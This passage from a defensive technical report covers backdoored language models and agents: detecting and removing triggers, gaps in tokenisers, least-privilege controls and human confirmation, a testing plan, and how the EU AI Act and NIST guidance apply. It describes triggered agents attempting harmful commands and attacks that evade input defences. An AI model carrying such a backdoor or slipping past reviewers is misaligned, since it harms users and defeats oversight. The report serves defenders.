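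The choice of test prompts made detection somewhat easier. A language model wrote most of them without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers had specified a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. A real defender can't be sure that their collection does. The method also produces only a ranking and doesn't determine whether the suspect model has a backdoor. A harmless speciality that the suspect model has and the reference model lacks could also rank highly.

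Finding the internal signs of a trigger doesn't show how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study of language-switching backdoors in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, identified internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Some of these features didn't control the behaviour, but removing certain others suppressed it. Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as unsolved, since weaknesses can remain after a repair. In some tests, specialised training that perturbs a model's internal state has removed backdoors better than ordinary safety training, but a defender who can replace a suspect model is safer doing so.

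### Byte-level and subword models

A more radical remedy for the tokeniser gaps is to drop the learned vocabulary and give the model the bytes of the text. Each text then has exactly one sequence, so there are no non-canonical tokenisations. Almost all under-trained tokens disappear too. Of the 256 possible byte values, 13 never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for text. A model trained only on valid text would not encounter them in training, but nobody can produce them by typing.

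Byte-level models are also more robust to spelling mistakes than subword models. A typing error changes one or two bytes, but it can replace a familiar subword token with several rare ones. Look-alike and invisible characters remain a problem because they change the bytes too.

The main disadvantage of byte-level models is that they process longer sequences. English averages roughly four bytes per subword token, so a text of 1,000 tokens becomes a sequence of about 4,000 bytes. This requires about four times as much computation in the parts of the network that process each position separately, and about sixteen times as much in attention, which compares positions in pairs. A Hindi character takes three bytes in UTF-8, while an unaccented English letter takes one, so a byte-level model still splits some languages much more finely than others.

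Google's ByT5, from 2021, was more robust to noisy text than its subword counterpart but slower. Meta's Byte Latent Transformer, from 2024, reduces the computation needed by grouping bytes into patches of varying length and running its largest network once per patch. Meta reported that it matched a subword model with 8 billion parameters, did about 8 points better on noisy text, and could run with half the computation with a small loss of quality. Byte-level models therefore do not necessarily need more computation than subword models, but switching to one still means pretraining a new model. Consistency training, normalisation and GlitchPatch can narrow particular gaps in an existing model.

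Changing the tokeniser can have the side benefit of disabling some backdoors, as Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025) found in *SteganoBackdoor*.

### Limits on what agents can do

No available detector can certify that a model has no backdoor, so developers of agents also need controls that work if the model is compromised. Natanzi and Tang recommend least privilege (giving an agent only the permissions its task requires), along with isolated environments, logs and human approval. They distinguish these deterministic controls from attempts to make the model more robust. An agent without permission to delete files can't delete them, even if a backdoor, a glitch token or an instruction hidden in a web page causes it to try. Such controls matter for attacks like Fogel and colleagues' altered chat templates, which got past every defence that examined the agent's inputs.

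Human confirmation is weaker because people make mistakes. Suppose an agent attempts a harmful command with probability $p$ each time it meets the trigger, and a reviewer stops a share $c$ of these attempts. After $m$ independent encounters, the chance that at least one command has run is

$$1-\big(1-p(1-c)\big)^m$$

For the largest agent that Hu and colleagues tested, $p$ was 0.509 with the ordinary trigger. A reviewer who stopped 95% of its attempts would still have a 56% chance of letting at least one through over 32 encounters. Reviewers who approve hundreds of routine actions a day would probably miss more than 5% of attempts.

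Confirmation is therefore best kept for a few actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending money, publishing a package or running downloaded code. The reviewer should see the exact command, not the agent's description of it, because a compromised model writes the description too. Both controls have drawbacks. For example, an agent that can't install software is less useful for setting up a computer, the setting in which Hu and colleagues' backdoor worked best.

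### A combined test plan

Each method described in this report finds only some of the weaknesses, so a developer needs several of them.

| Test | What to do | What to report | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage by group | Count the training examples for each group and test each one against carefully checked labels | Error rates and sensitivity for every group, with margins of error | Groups that nobody thought to define |
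| Vocabulary audit | Encode and decode every entry, rank entries by their embeddings and ask the model to repeat the suspects | Confirmed under-trained tokens, and any token missing from the original developer's file | Tokens that the model can copy but doesn't understand |
| Resegmentation | Run the same prompts in canonical and random tokenisations in every supported language | Changes in accuracy, unsafe answers and needless refusals, including the worst cases | Rare splits that random sampling doesn't produce |
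| Trigger search | Scan for memorised strings, try special and rare tokens, and compare the model with a clean one | Candidate triggers, and the scanner's results on models with known backdoors | Ordinary-text triggers outside the contexts tested |

The order of the tests matters because some supply material for others. The vocabulary audit produces a list of rare tokens for the trigger search. The coverage test shows which topics, languages and document types had the least clean data, so those are sensible contexts to search for ordinary-text triggers. Random prompts are a poor substitute, because a test with 10,000 of them has only a 1% chance of including a trigger that occurs in one prompt in a million.

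Small groups need more test examples than developers often collect. If none of 25 harmful requests in a language gets an unsafe answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 11%. A developer needs roughly 300 requests without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. Testing many groups can also produce false alarms. With 50 groups and the usual 5% significance level, two or three will appear to have a problem by chance, so a developer should repeat the test on new examples before changing the model.

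The trigger search needs a control as well. A developer can plant harmless backdoors in a copy of the model and check whether the scanner finds them. If it doesn't, a clean result for the original is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. Some of the planted backdoors should use ordinary text as the trigger, because strange strings are easier to find.

Developers should repeat the plan after any change to the data, tokeniser or weights. Fine-tuning can add a backdoor or make one visible, as it did for Hu and colleagues' agents, and a tokeniser transplant adds embeddings that earlier tests did not cover. File integrity checks can show which parts of a downloaded model have changed and need retesting.

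### The EU AI Act and NIST's taxonomy

Two articles of the EU's AI Act address data coverage and attacks for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used, and requires developers to look for biases and gaps. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also requires developers to address, where appropriate, attacks including data poisoning, the poisoning of pretrained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

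Neither article's requirements apply to these systems yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. Other high-risk systems, mainly those built into products already covered by EU safety law, have until August 2028. The data governance duties themselves are unchanged. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendments are largely cosmetic and mainly buy time.

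NIST's taxonomy of attacks is voluntary guidance, with no deadlines or pass marks. Natanzi and Tang say it provides shared vocabulary and categories of mitigation. The table shows how the test plan relates to both documents.

| Test | AI Act | NIST's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage by group | Article 10, on representative data and gaps | Not an attack, but shows where poisoning or evasion may be easier |
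| Vocabulary audit | Not named, though relevant to robustness under Article 15 | Useful against evasion and tampering with model files |
| Resegmentation | Article 15, on inputs designed to cause mistakes | Evasion of a finished model |
| Trigger search | Article 15, on poisoned data and components | Poisoning and backdoors |

A developer could comply with Article 10's wording and still have few examples of a small group, because a representative dataset includes the group only in proportion to its size and the Act sets no minimum number of examples. Article 15 doesn't specify a detection rate for backdoors either, which is understandable because one scanner's rate can vary widely between sets of models.

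NIST's categories can make test results easier to interpret because they require testers to state what the attacker knows and controls. A result of "no backdoor found" is much stronger if the test covered ordinary-text triggers planted by someone who knew how the scanner worked than if it covered only fixed strings planted by someone who didn't.
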